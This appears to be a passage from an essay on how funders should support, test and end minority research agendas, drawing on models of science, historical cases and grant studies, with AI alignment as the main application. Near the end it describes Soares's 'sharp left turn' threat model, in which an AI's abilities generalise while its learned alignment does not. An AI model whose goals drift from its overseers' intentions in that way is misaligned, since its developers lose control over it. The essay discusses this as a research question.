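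The wish to conform further discourages exploration. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models a scientist who values option A at its expected success rate plus k(a − b), where a and b are the numbers of colleagues who chose A and B in the last round and k is the strength of the wish to conform. If k is 0.01 and all ten of the scientist's colleagues chose A, option A gains 0.1 and option B loses 0.1, so the scientist will try B only if it seems more than 20 percentage points better. Weatherall and O'Connor find that conformity generally makes a community less likely to agree on the truth and can split it into lasting camps.

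### What too much diversity costs

Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor, who also worked on the study with Rosenstock, reviewed these models to find out how a real research community could get enough diversity without too much. Time spent on a worse theory slows progress, and in medicine it can harm patients. If disagreement lasts too long, each camp may stop learning from the other. Companies can also exploit disagreement, as when tobacco companies paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

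Wu and O'Connor reject most of the methods that produce diversity in simulations. A field would have to hold fewer conferences or publish more slowly to limit communication, which would deprive everyone of useful evidence. They make an exception for temporary isolation. The four teams that produced images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately before comparing their results, so one team's mistakes couldn't spread to the others.

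Some of the other ways to keep a research community diverse are unjust. Diversity can last longer if a dominant group ignores evidence from a marginalised one. It also lasts longer when companies read everyone else's research and keep their own secret. In simulations of this, the companies tend to reach the truth more often, while the scientists who share their work may be left with the worse theory. Wu and O'Connor would require companies to share their results. If AI companies keep the failures of their favoured alignment methods secret, outside researchers can't tell when an alternative deserves another look.

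They think funding bodies offer a better way. A single gambler can do well by usually playing the slot machine that looks best and trying the others a small share of the time, perhaps less often as evidence accumulates. Funders can imitate this by giving most of their money to the most promising approaches and a smaller amount to the rest. For example, if 5 percent of the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety did the exploring, those 30 people could stay on the same approaches for years, so nobody would have to keep changing fields.

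Wu and O'Connor suggest long grants where changing subjects is expensive, and some compensation for researchers who take on a high risk of failure. They also note that, under medical ethics, doctors shouldn't give patients a treatment they believe is worse just to keep research diverse. Funders can instead look for doctors who sincerely prefer that treatment.

The proposal depends on funders being able to judge which approaches are most promising. Wu and O'Connor acknowledge that scientists often disagree about this and that real evidence is much harder to compare than slot machine payouts.

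### What happens when scientists follow apparent success

Zollman's scientists may have bad luck, but they can at least see whether a trial succeeded. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates scientists who can't easily tell how good their theories are. Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations with 20 to 200 scientists, who each trained a small neural network as a theory of an artificial world. The scientists could copy parts of theories that seemed successful, but they could see only how well a theory fitted the data they had collected. Louis and Dubova could also see how well it fitted the rest of that world.

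Theories looked better than they were, whether or not scientists copied one another, and the gap was much larger on complex problems. As scientists' preference for copying apparent success grew stronger, the worst quarter of theories improved (a correlation of 0.36), the best quarter got worse (−0.57), and the average hardly changed. Scientists dropped the poorest ideas but explored too few alternatives to find excellent ones.

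When a field needs only one approach to succeed, keeping its best approaches matters most, though dropping the worst also helps if developers might otherwise rely on them. Alignment researchers can see how a method performs on today's models, but they need to know how it will perform on more capable ones, and the two may differ.

Funders could encourage more varied ways of judging success. *Better than best* (Wu 2024) finds that a group can do better when its members choose at random among solutions better than their own than when they always adopt the best available. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* reports that moderate disagreement about how to evaluate theories can also help under certain conditions.

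Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated 24 scientists who could each keep two theories in mind, phlogiston and oxygen. After 80 rounds, the evidence began to favour oxygen, but only four of the scientists could see that evidence clearly. The other 20 came to accept oxygen when colleagues shared which theory they favoured. When colleagues shared only what each theory predicted, the 20 made better predictions but had not fully accepted oxygen by the end of the simulation.

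This suggests that researchers with unusually good evidence should publish their results and also say plainly which approach they now favour. But a mistaken verdict would presumably spread in the same way. Hallgren and colleagues point out that the study can't show whether keeping a losing theory alive is worthwhile, because both theories stayed available throughout.

### Four rules for stopping

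An agenda's lack of results counts against it only if a sound agenda would probably have produced some by then. Let p be the chance that the agenda is sound, and h the chance that a sound agenda produces a convincing result in any one year. After t years without one, the chance that it is sound is:

p(1 − h)^t / (p(1 − h)^t + 1 − p)

Suppose an agenda starts with a 10 percent chance of being sound. If a sound agenda has a 20 percent chance of producing results each year, five years without results lower the chance that this one is sound to 3.5 percent. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, they lower it only to 7.9 percent. Five years without results are therefore strong evidence against a fast experimental agenda and weak evidence against a slow theoretical one. Funders can respond to a lack of results with several rules, each of which leads to its own mistakes.

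| Rule | What it may wrongly end | What it may wrongly prolong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after a fixed term | Sound agendas that need longer than the term | Agendas that fail early in the term |
| Stop after a missed milestone | Agendas that find something valuable but unplanned | Agendas that can pass an easy or badly chosen test |
| Stop when an agenda no longer predicts new facts (Lakatos's test) | Mathematical work and programmes too young to make predictions | Programmes that predict many details but are wrong about the main question |
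| Reduce the agenda to a small group that could restart it | Agendas that need many people to make progress | Mistaken ideas whose last supporters never give up |

A fixed term lets researchers plan and spares them from having to show progress every few months. But if a sound agenda had a 20 percent chance each year of producing its first convincing result, a five-year term would end a third of such agendas before they produced one. If the chance were 5 percent, it would end 77 percent of them. Funders should therefore set the term according to how long a first result is likely to take. Researchers can estimate this in their applications. They will probably be too optimistic, but funders can compare their estimates with how long similar work has taken.

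Milestones give funders a reason to stop early, but a single test can mislead. Suppose a sound agenda passes a yearly test 70 percent of the time and an unsound one 30 percent. A funder who stops at the first failure will keep only 34 percent of sound agendas through three tests, along with 3 percent of unsound ones. Requiring two passes out of three keeps 78 percent of sound agendas, but also 22 percent of unsound ones. That makes sense when an agenda is cheap to continue and hard to rebuild. Louis and Dubova's results suggest that people outside the agenda should choose some of the test cases, since a theory can fit its own researchers' data well and fail on other data.

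The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by whether it still predicts new facts. Researchers protect a programme's core assumptions by adjusting its secondary ones. The programme is progressing if these adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known facts. An interpretability agenda could pass this test by predicting how a model will respond to untried inputs. A theorem isn't a prediction of this kind, so a funder might judge a mathematical agenda by whether its concepts solve problems they weren't designed for.

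In 1950 Lakatos's test would probably have favoured the wrong theory of ulcers. Researchers who blamed acid had good reason to expect that cutting the nerve controlling it would help patients, and it did. Those who blamed bacteria had reported findings that others couldn't repeat. Shaw's *False Epistemologies* quotes Lakatos's warning that scientists who eliminate a "falsified" theory may be eliminating a true one. Lakatos set no deadline by which a degenerating programme had to recover, which protects programmes that are slow to succeed but gives funders no rule for when to stop.

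The test also works better if a rival approach survives. Hallgren and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's argument that people often see an accepted theory's failures only when they compare it with an incompatible alternative. If funders stop funding the last serious alternative, the favoured approach may look better than it is.

Reducing an agenda to a few people is the easiest of the four rules to reverse. Warren's observation came 25 years after Palmer's study. Paying two people for that long at $300,000 a year each, the illustrative figure used earlier, would cost $15 million. The grant would also have to pay for successors, because a group that small can easily end when its members leave.

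A restart group also needs a reason to restart, so the funder and researchers could agree in advance on events that would trigger a new review, such as a favoured method failing an important test or a new tool making a difficult experiment possible. Without such an agreement, the group may continue for decades because it costs so little that nobody bothers to close it.

These rules can be used in sequence. A funder could support an agenda for a term based on how quickly it is expected to progress, and test it more than once during that time. If it does badly, the funder could pay for a full write-up and keep a few people working on it. Ending the agenda entirely makes sense when researchers have shown that a central claim is false, when the work turns out to be dangerous, or when nobody competent wants to continue it.

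### When there is little feedback

All of these rules require evidence to arrive in time to use it. Zollman's scientists can run thousands of trials, and a failed trial doesn't prevent the next one. Some alignment research works like this, because researchers can train a model in several ways, compare the results and try again within weeks.

Other questions are harder to test, such as whether a method will control a system much more capable than its overseers. Nobody can test that directly until such a system exists, and the first serious failure could be irreversible. Tests on weaker models are informative only if the method works the same way on more capable ones, and researchers often disagree about whether it does.

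If a test is equally likely to go badly whether or not an agenda is sound, a bad result should not change the funder's opinion of the agenda. An agenda can lose every comparison on today's models and still be more promising for future ones. This weakens the case for dropping an agenda because it is losing on current evidence.

But poor feedback also weakens the case for patience. Transient diversity is useful because scientists eventually learn which option is better and move to it. If no decisive evidence will arrive before developers build very capable systems, the funder won't learn which approach is better by waiting. The funder then has to divide effort according to present estimates, as in Kitcher's models, and revise the division when someone finds a new argument, proof or indirect test.

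Most agendas include some questions that researchers can test now and others that they can't. A theory of how training shapes a model's goals, for instance, may make claims about small models that researchers can check this year and claims about superhuman systems that they can't. A funder can reasonably stop funding such an agenda if its claims about small models repeatedly fail and its researchers can't explain why. Success on those claims would justify more funding, but it would be much weaker evidence about superhuman systems than about small models.

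## What happened when other sciences kept or dropped unpopular approaches

Alignment is too young for anyone to know which of its small agendas deserved support. Older sciences have faced similar choices, and in some of them the outcomes are now known. Researchers have also compared how different funding methods affect what scientists produce, mostly in biomedicine.

### Neural networks out of favour

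A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, but in 2004 most computer scientists were working on other techniques. That year the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit, provided $2.5 million over five years for a programme that Geoffrey Hinton and a few colleagues had proposed, according to *‘Future leaders’* (Hemmadi, 2024). CIFAR had supported Hinton since 1987, according to its own account, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024).

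The grant of $500,000 a year mainly brought together people who already had university posts, and was too small to fund a whole field. From 2005 the programme also ran a summer school. It had 28 participants in its first year, many from three small groups in Toronto, Montreal and New York. Students presented their work in the mornings and tried out one another's models in the afternoons. One Toronto student had been stuck on a problem for months when he saw a rival from Montreal present the solution. Attendance was still only about 40 in 2014, but rose to more than 100 in 2016. Early participants went on to senior positions at the largest AI companies, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI.

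This fits Collins's theory well. Schopenhauer had an income but no successors, while CIFAR paid for meetings and teaching that let a small school of thought train successors.

It is less clear how much difference CIFAR made. Universities paid the researchers' salaries, and Canada's research council also supported Hinton. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, which was not part of the programme, was winning image-recognition contests with neural networks by 2011. Faster graphics chips and much larger collections of labelled images helped everyone working on neural networks. The programme probably made neural networks mature sooner, but they might well have survived without it.

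Supporters of neural networks could also prove their case. In a 2012 contest, a network built by Hinton's students left the right label out of its five guesses for 15 percent of images, compared with 26 percent for the best competing system. Computer scientists who had ignored Hinton for years could check the result, and many soon changed methods.

### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

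Since the early 1990s, the leading explanation of Alzheimer's disease has been that a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain and sets off the damage. Critics say this idea crowded out its rivals. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen researchers who said their papers and grant applications were rejected and their careers stalled because they studied other explanations. Ruth Itzhaki, who has argued since the 1990s that a herpes virus contributes to the disease, struggled for decades to fund her work.

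Defenders of the hypothesis reply that it became dominant because the evidence for it was good. Rare mutations that increase production of harmful forms of amyloid cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and another mutation that reduces amyloid production protects against it. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and most develop the disease's brain changes by age 40.

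After many failures, drugs that remove amyloid have also had some success. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, reported in 2022, those who took lecanemab declined 27 percent more slowly over 18 months than those on a placebo. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. About 13 percent of those on the drug had brain swelling, compared with 2 percent on the placebo. A second drug, donanemab, slowed decline by a similar amount in a trial reported in 2023.

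Some rival ideas have now had proper trials too. In 2025 researchers reported that an antiviral drug had not helped 120 people with early Alzheimer's who had been infected with herpes. Later that year semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that some researchers hoped would protect the brain, failed to slow the disease in two trials with about 3,800 participants. But a study in Wales, which compared people born just before and just after the cutoff date for a shingles vaccine, found that vaccination prevented about one in five dementia diagnoses over seven years, so the idea that viruses play some part remains plausible.

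The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) increased its annual spending on Alzheimer's research from roughly $500 million in 2012 to more than $3 billion a decade later, funding the work of thousands of researchers. By 2025 most Alzheimer's drugs in trials had targets other than amyloid.

The critics' stronger argument is about delay, since they can't show that a neglected idea would have produced a better drug. The antiviral in the 2025 trial had been on the market since the 1990s, so a funder could have paid for a similar trial many years earlier. Even a negative result would have been useful, because researchers could have moved on to other explanations or to treating people before symptoms appear.

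### Uranium enrichment in the Manhattan Project

The US government deliberately funded several approaches at once when it set out to build an atomic bomb. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type needed for a bomb, and it is very hard to separate from the rest. In May 1942 the government's scientific advisers could not tell which of five methods of producing bomb material would be quickest. Three methods enriched uranium, and two made plutonium. The advisers feared that Germany was ahead and that a wrong choice would delay the bomb by months, so they recommended pursuing all five.

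| Enrichment method | What the project did | Wartime cost | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Built a full-sized plant from 1943 | $478 million | Did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Gaseous diffusion | Built a full-sized plant from 1943 | $512 million | Supplied partly enriched uranium in 1945, then replaced the electromagnetic method |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | Passed it over, then built a plant in 1944 | $16 million | Supplied slightly enriched uranium to the other plants |
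| Gas centrifuge | Dropped it in late 1942 | Small | Now enriches nearly all the world's commercial uranium |

The third method is closest to a minority agenda. The project's leaders passed it over partly because it needed huge amounts of steam, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy at pilot scale. In 1944, when the two main plants were having problems, J. Robert Oppenheimer pointed out that Abelson's method could give them a better starting material. It raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.7 percent to just under 0.9 percent, too little for a bomb but enough to make the other plants more productive. Because Abelson had a working pilot plant, engineers could copy it and begin production within months. Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later regretted not starting sooner.

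A weak approach can be worth keeping because it makes a stronger one work better. A theory of how AI systems form concepts, for example, might never solve alignment but could still help interpretability researchers decide where to look. Kitcher's models leave out this kind of benefit because they treat approaches as alternatives.

The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge, which later turned out to be the best way to enrich uranium. Dropping it was probably still the right decision, because the project had to finish within three years and engineers needed many more to make centrifuges reliable. An approach that is best in the long run can therefore be a poor hedge when results are needed soon.

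The parallel programme was also expensive. The electromagnetic plant alone employed about 22,000 people at its peak. The scientists faced less uncertainty than alignment researchers do, because they agreed that each method could separate uranium in principle, and they could measure the result in every batch.

### Google's second look at cold fusion

In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, at room temperature. They ran electricity through palladium in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and reported far more heat than chemistry could explain. Others could not reproduce the result. Berlinguette recounts in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that within months a US government panel recommended against further funding. A small community continued the research, with its own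 meetings and journals.

Matt Trevithick, a programme manager at Google, thought scientists had settled the question of cold fusion too quickly. In 2015 he invited researchers from several North American institutions to re-examine it, and about 30 took part at the project's peak. Greshko (2019), in *Cold fusion remains elusive—but these scientists may revive the quest*, reports that Google spent $10 million over about four years. Two of the Google engineers on the project had argued that energy research should give 70 percent of its money to core technologies, 20 percent to cutting-edge work and 10 percent to high-risk ideas like cold fusion.

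The researchers spent several months choosing three experiments and agreed from the start to publish all their results, including failures. In one experiment they heated hydrogen with powdered metals, which some supporters of cold fusion claimed would release extra heat. They built four unusually precise instruments to measure heat and ran 420 trials, but none clearly showed extra heat. In another experiment they looked for tritium, a product of fusion, and found no excess. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* that the programme had found no evidence of cold fusion.

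The remaining experiment was less conclusive. Supporters say the heat appears only when palladium holds at least seven deuterium atoms for every eight palladium atoms. The team found this ratio extremely hard to reach and the usual way of measuring it unreliable. Berlinguette therefore still thinks scientists may have dismissed cold fusion too early. Funders may not be able to settle a question for good if a theory's supporters can always name conditions that nobody has yet met.

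The project did produce other results, including a better way to measure deuterium in palladium. One team found that fusion at low energies, though still extremely rare, happened 100 to 160 times as often as the team had expected. Other funders then supported related work. In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported that using electricity to force extra deuterium into palladium raised the rate of fusion by an average of 15 percent (University of British Columbia, *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates*, 2025).

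That result doesn't vindicate the 1989 claim. The reactor produces fusion by firing deuterium into a metal target, which physicists first did in 1934, and it uses more energy than it releases. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) describes the reactor as unlikely to lead to a new source of energy.

Google paid for a test of cold fusion by researchers who had no reputation to protect in the field, so outsiders could believe the result. Another negative result from cold fusion's opponents, or a positive one from its supporters, would have persuaded few people. A funder could test a disputed alignment agenda in the same way. Doing this for every agenda would cost far more than $10 million, but $10 million is only about 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

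### Why famous cases mislead

People remember unpopular ideas that succeeded and forget most of those that failed. This survivorship bias makes neural networks and the bacterial theory of ulcers poor evidence of how often unpopular ideas succeed.

The distortion can be very large. Suppose funders support 100 unpopular approaches and five succeed. If historians write about every success but only one failure in 50, they will describe five successes and about two failures. A reader would conclude that unpopular approaches succeed around 70 percent of the time, when the figure is 5 percent. Including cold fusion as an example doesn't correct this, because it was already world-famous when it failed, while most failed minority approaches leave little more than a few uncited papers.

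Success stories can also make a reckless decision look wise. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised dropping the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals. Capecchi put almost all the money into the third, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He has written that his funding would have ended if the work had not produced strong results in time. Nobody knows how many scientists took a similar risk and lost their laboratories.

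A better method is to start with everyone who received a certain kind of support, then follow the failures as well as the successes.

### Longer support for biologists

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute funds people rather than projects, usually for five years. It renews most of them at least once and gives those it drops two more years of money while they look for other support. A standard NIH grant pays for a defined project, lasts three to five years and is harder to renew after a failure.

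Azoulay and colleagues compared Hughes investigators with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who still relied mainly on NIH funding. Hughes investigators are already outstanding scientists when they are chosen, so comparing them with the average biologist would prove little. After removing people with no good match, the researchers had 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. The researchers gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators, then compared how much each group's output had changed.

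| Outcome | Estimated effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | +55% |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | +97% |
| Papers less cited than any the scientist wrote before appointment | +35% |

The last row suggests that the investigators took more risks, since simply picking rising stars would not obviously lead to more flops. The investigators also changed topics more. The gap in output took four or five years to appear, so a review after three years would have found that the programme made no difference. Fortunately, the institute's first review was lenient. It ended about 15 percent of appointments, and a scientist's achievements made no clear difference to the decision. The second review ended 28 percent of the remaining appointments, and achievements did affect those decisions.

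These scientists were not chosen at random, so the committee may have recognised qualities that the statistics did not measure. The blog Nintil suggests that the effects may be too large to be believable. The investigators also had more money, and they produced no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the programme might not work as well on a larger scale, because it selects only exceptional people.

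In a later study, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes. Longer grants made only tenured academics more willing to take risks, and the effects were small. If that is right, the Hughes programme may have worked largely by choosing people who already wanted to explore. Many researchers on small alignment agendas have no permanent post, so a longer grant on its own might not make them bolder.

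### Whether to spread the money

Funders with a fixed budget also have to choose between a few large grants and many small ones. For *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2019), Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Nineteen of these measured how grant size relates to the resulting research. In 17 of them, bigger grants brought no benefit, did worse, or brought diminishing gains above a certain size. The other two found that bigger grants did better, but didn't check whether the gains diminished.

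The funding level at which returns fell varied widely. In one set of NIH grants, laboratories gained only modestly from funding above about $300,000, and their output fell above about $750,000. In another set, the turning point was about $4.5 million. A South African study compared holders of well-funded research chairs with similar researchers who had none, and estimated that each extra paper from the chair holders cost 22 times as much.

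Aagaard and colleagues also conclude that grants can be too small. Most of the studies they reviewed measured success by counting papers or citations, and ten of the 24 that looked at funding and performance used only simple correlations. North American biomedicine dominated the literature. They called the overall results "not clear-cut" in an article for Research Professional News.

The main difficulty for a funder of alignment research is that these studies are about individuals and laboratories. Aagaard and colleagues deliberately left out research on how funding is divided between specialities. A funder could follow their advice by splitting one large interpretability grant among ten interpretability groups, but this would do little to protect the field if interpretability failed. The thresholds also don't show that Resolution's $160 million grant is too big, because it is meant to support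 dozens of people. But they suggest that a funder could take some money from the best-funded laboratories without losing much.

### How reviewers treat disagreement

An unpopular approach is likely to divide reviewers, and the usual way of choosing grants ignores how much they disagree. At the NIH, a panel scores each proposal, and the agency funds the proposals with the best average scores until the money runs out. A proposal that every reviewer thinks is good will beat one that half of them think is brilliant and half think is hopeless.

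In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether scientists would choose this way themselves. They asked 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants to rank proposals in sets of four. Each proposal had a real title and 30 invented reviewer scores. The researchers cared most about the average score, but when averages were equal they tended to prefer the proposal whose reviewers disagreed more. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, for one extra unit of variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

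This preference is mild, but following it would change about 5 percent of funding decisions across four sets of scores, including some from real competitions. Two of the invented proposals had the same average score of 6.3, so the NIH's rule would place both near the middle of the ranking. Ranking by the researchers' preferences would move the more disputed one up to the 63rd percentile and the other down to the 44th.

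The figure rises to about 10 percent when it is based on the preferences of the researchers who knew a proposal's subject best. They were the most willing to back disputed work, while those furthest from the subject gave disagreement almost no weight. This is a problem for small alignment agendas, because when only three people work on an agenda, few outside evaluators know the work well.

Carson and colleagues gave another 250 researchers a budget to fund four out of ten proposals, then cut or raised it. When the researchers had to drop a proposal, they tended to drop a disputed one. When they could add one, they were no more likely to choose a disputed proposal than a safe one. Growth in AI safety funding may therefore do little for disputed agendas unless funders deliberately support them.

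The experiment measured what scientists prefer, which may differ from what produces good science. No real money was at stake, and only about 9 percent of invitees completed the experiment. The NIH doesn't release individual reviewers' scores, so Carson and colleagues couldn't check whether disputed projects achieve more. Some proposals divide reviewers because they are original, and others because only half the reviewers noticed a fatal mistake. The participants seemed aware of this, since they didn't particularly favor proposals whose scores were split between two extremes.

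### What carries over to alignment

This evidence doesn't show how often minority agendas succeed. Three of the four cases are well known because something dramatic happened, and the systematic studies compare people and grants within mainstream biology. A funder would need other evidence to claim, for example, that one small agenda in ten will succeed.

The studies also measure success by citations, which would be especially misleading in alignment. Most people who could cite an alignment paper work on the large agendas, so a paper useful to those agendas will get more citations than an equally good paper on the learning-theoretic agenda.

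Alzheimer's research shows the danger of relying on convenient measures. For years, researchers could measure amyloid in the brain much more easily than they could help patients. Drugs called BACE inhibitors cut amyloid production by more than half, but trials eventually showed that patients who took them did no better than other patients, and in some trials they did slightly worse. Alignment researchers have to rely on tests of today's models, and they may not get a comparable trial in time.

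The lessons about how to organise support depend less on having a clear final test. Meetings and a summer school like CIFAR's would be as easy to arrange for agent foundations as they were for neural networks, and would probably help its researchers find students and catch mistakes. Hughes investigators took time to pull ahead, which is a reason not to judge exploratory work after a year or two. Google's project suggests that capable outsiders can examine a discredited idea and find useful things even when the idea fails.

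Abelson's pilot plant is the best argument for keeping an agenda small rather than closing it. The Army could expand thermal diffusion in months because Abelson had already solved the practical problems. A small alignment group would probably take longer to grow, because training 40 theorists is much harder than copying more than 2,000 steel columns.

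## Telling a neglected agenda from a weak one

Abelson's method was too weak to make a bomb on its own, but everyone agreed that it separated uranium. With most minority alignment agendas, nobody can be as sure that the approach works at all. Some may rest on a mistake that no amount of time or staff would fix, and a funder gains no protection by keeping those going.

### The case for letting weak agendas end

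The case for letting the worst agendas end has three premises: experts can rank agendas well enough to find the worst ones, good researchers are scarce, and funding a hopeless approach gives no protection if other approaches fail. If all three are true, funders should let those agendas end so that their researchers can do something more useful.

A rough ranking of agendas can be enough, and specialists can often find a false assumption in an agenda or show that its goal would be useless even if researchers reached it. But nobody knows how reliable these judgements are. Investors eventually learn which companies failed, whereas reviewers have no list of successful alignment agendas to check their judgements against, so they could agree for years and all be wrong. People who trust the rankings reply that a funder has to choose somehow, and that ignoring experts would favour whoever writes the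 most persuasive application. That is a good reason to give highly ranked agendas most of the money, but a weaker reason to close the lowest-ranked ones, because closing an agenda is harder to undo than giving it a small share.

The premise about scarcity matters only if researchers can move to other agendas. Some clearly can. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team changed direction over about a year and found that its members' skills carried over well. Others can't or won't. A mathematician who came to alignment for the theory of agents might go back to mathematics if that work ended, and alignment would gain nothing. Newcomers are more flexible because they have yet to specialise, so a funder could keep paying committed researchers but stop paying to train new ones, in which case the agenda would end when the committed researchers left.

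The premise about hopeless approaches is true by definition, since an approach that can't work won't work when the favourite fails either. But reviewers can only estimate whether an approach is hopeless. If they give an agenda a 1 percent chance of success, and there is a 10 percent chance that they have misunderstood it and the real figure is 20 percent, the funder should put its chance of success at 2.9 percent. However, the same allowance for error could justify funding almost any idea, including thousands that no funder has considered. So the funder needs a specific reason to think that reviewers have misjudged this agenda.

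### Two ways to be wrong

A funder makes an error of commission by supporting an agenda that can't work, and an error of omission by refusing one that could. Stricter review reduces errors of commission but increases errors of omission. Suppose there are 100 small agendas, five of them sound, and each employs four people at the $300,000 a year assumed earlier. Strict reviewers approve 40 percent of the sound agendas and 5 percent of the unsound ones, while lenient reviewers approve 80 percent and 30 percent.

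| Reviewers | Sound agendas funded | Sound agendas missed | Unsound agendas funded | Yearly cost | Researchers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 3 | about 5 | $8 million | 27 |
| Lenient | 4 | 1 | about 28 | $39 million | 130 |

Lenient reviewing finds two more sound agendas for an extra $31 million a year. A funder with only $40 million would have to give up most of its other work to pay for this, and when money is that scarce, funding a bad agenda usually means refusing a better one. For a funder that commits $1 billion a year, the extra cost is about 3 percent of the budget, and missing two sound agendas is probably a worse mistake than funding some weak ones.

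More money doesn't make researchers less scarce, though, and the extra 103 would be about a sixth of the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety. The loss depends on what they would have done otherwise. If only a quarter would have joined better agendas, lenient reviewing deprives those agendas of about 26 people. A rich funder can therefore be lenient with agendas that attract people from outside the field, but should be stricter with those that recruit from inside it.

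Funders also notice failed grants more than mistaken rejections. They have a record of each grant that failed, but they can easily forget a researcher they refused who then took another job. A funder that learns only from the grants it made will probably become too strict.

### Why agendas fail one another's tests

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reviewed about a dozen alignment plans and concluded that most of them avoid the central difficulty, which he had described in *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point begin to work far outside its training, but that whatever alignment it has learned will not. He calls this the sharp left turn. Similarly, evolution shaped people to leave descendants, but they invented birth control once they were clever enough.

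Most of the plans fail Soares's test because they assume this won't happen or leave it for someone else to solve. Training an AI to be truthful, for example, would help only if people could keep a very capable system aimed at the truth, and Soares thinks nobody knows how to keep such a system aimed at any goal. Dividing AI into many narrow services would avoid the problem, but he expects somebody to build a more general system before the services can make the world safe. Wentworth later made a similar complaint about the field.

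Soares judged what an agenda aims at separately from how likely it is to succeed, and a few small agendas passed on their aims. He doubted the main hypothesis of natural abstractions and didn't expect the agenda to succeed, but he wanted people to work on it because he thought success would solve a large part of the problem. He also saw some promise in the work of Vanessa Kosoy and of Scott Garrabrant, another theorist with MIRI's support.

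Soares wrote that he might start to think the odds were favourable if 200 people were pursuing a hundred such agendas and the agendas were fairly unrelated. If each agenda independently had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63 percent. But each agenda would have only two people on average, and if theory needs many more than that, 1 percent is too optimistic.

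Several of the researchers whose plans Soares criticised replied in online comments. The researcher who wrote most of the truthfulness paper's section on alignment said they had never meant truthfulness to avoid the central difficulties and expected to run into many of them. A researcher on eliciting latent knowledge answered that the method wasn't designed for a sharp left turn. Another agreed that the plans he favoured didn't deal with one, but said he thought it unlikely and was working on the situations he did expect. A fourth thought there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that Soares was right, and objected more to his confidence than to his worry.

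The survey is a poor guide to the individual plans. Soares wrote most of it as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, warned that he was probably misunderstanding them, and didn't check most of the dialogues with the researchers themselves. Wentworth, for instance, replied that Soares had misdescribed what Wentworth spent most of his time on. But more accurate descriptions wouldn't have removed the disagreement about whether a sharp left turn is likely.

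People with quite different views of the alignment problem complain that it is neglected. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also argues that far too little serious work goes into aligning superhuman systems, but it treats alignment as a solvable machine-learning problem that researchers can study on increasingly advanced models. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers Soares criticised, takes a position between the two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, he calls most current language models pretty well aligned but says he is still very worried about future ones.

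Reviewers can therefore agree about every agenda and still rank them in opposite orders. The following chances of success are invented.

| Agenda | If abilities generalise suddenly and alignment doesn't | If both improve gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Better training of current models | 0% | 30% |
| A theory of agents | 10% | 1% |

A reviewer who thinks a sudden change is 90 percent likely gives the theory a 9.1 percent chance overall and better training 3 percent, while a reviewer who thinks it is 20 percent likely gives them 2.8 percent and 24 percent. Averaging the reviewers' scores would hide why they disagree. A funder would learn more by asking each reviewer how likely each version of the problem is and, separately, how well the agenda would do under that version.

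The more optimistic reviewer also has a reason to fund the theory. Of the theory's 2.8 percentage points, 2 come from the case in which better training can't work. So the theory is a useful hedge even though it looks much worse than its rival. This is one argument for a champion rule, under which one evaluator's strong support can be enough for funding.

### What MIRI's change of strategy shows about agent foundations

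Agent foundations did well on Soares's test, but the institute that pioneered it now puts most of its effort elsewhere. This looks like strong evidence against the agenda, because few people had more reason to believe in it than the institute's researchers.

According to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024), MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013 and moved in 2017 to alignment research that involved more engineering. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans while supporting both lines of research on a smaller scale, and in 2023 it shifted its strategy towards policy and communications. Soares was describing the engineering work, so it is a mistake to quote "largely failed" as a judgement on agent foundations.

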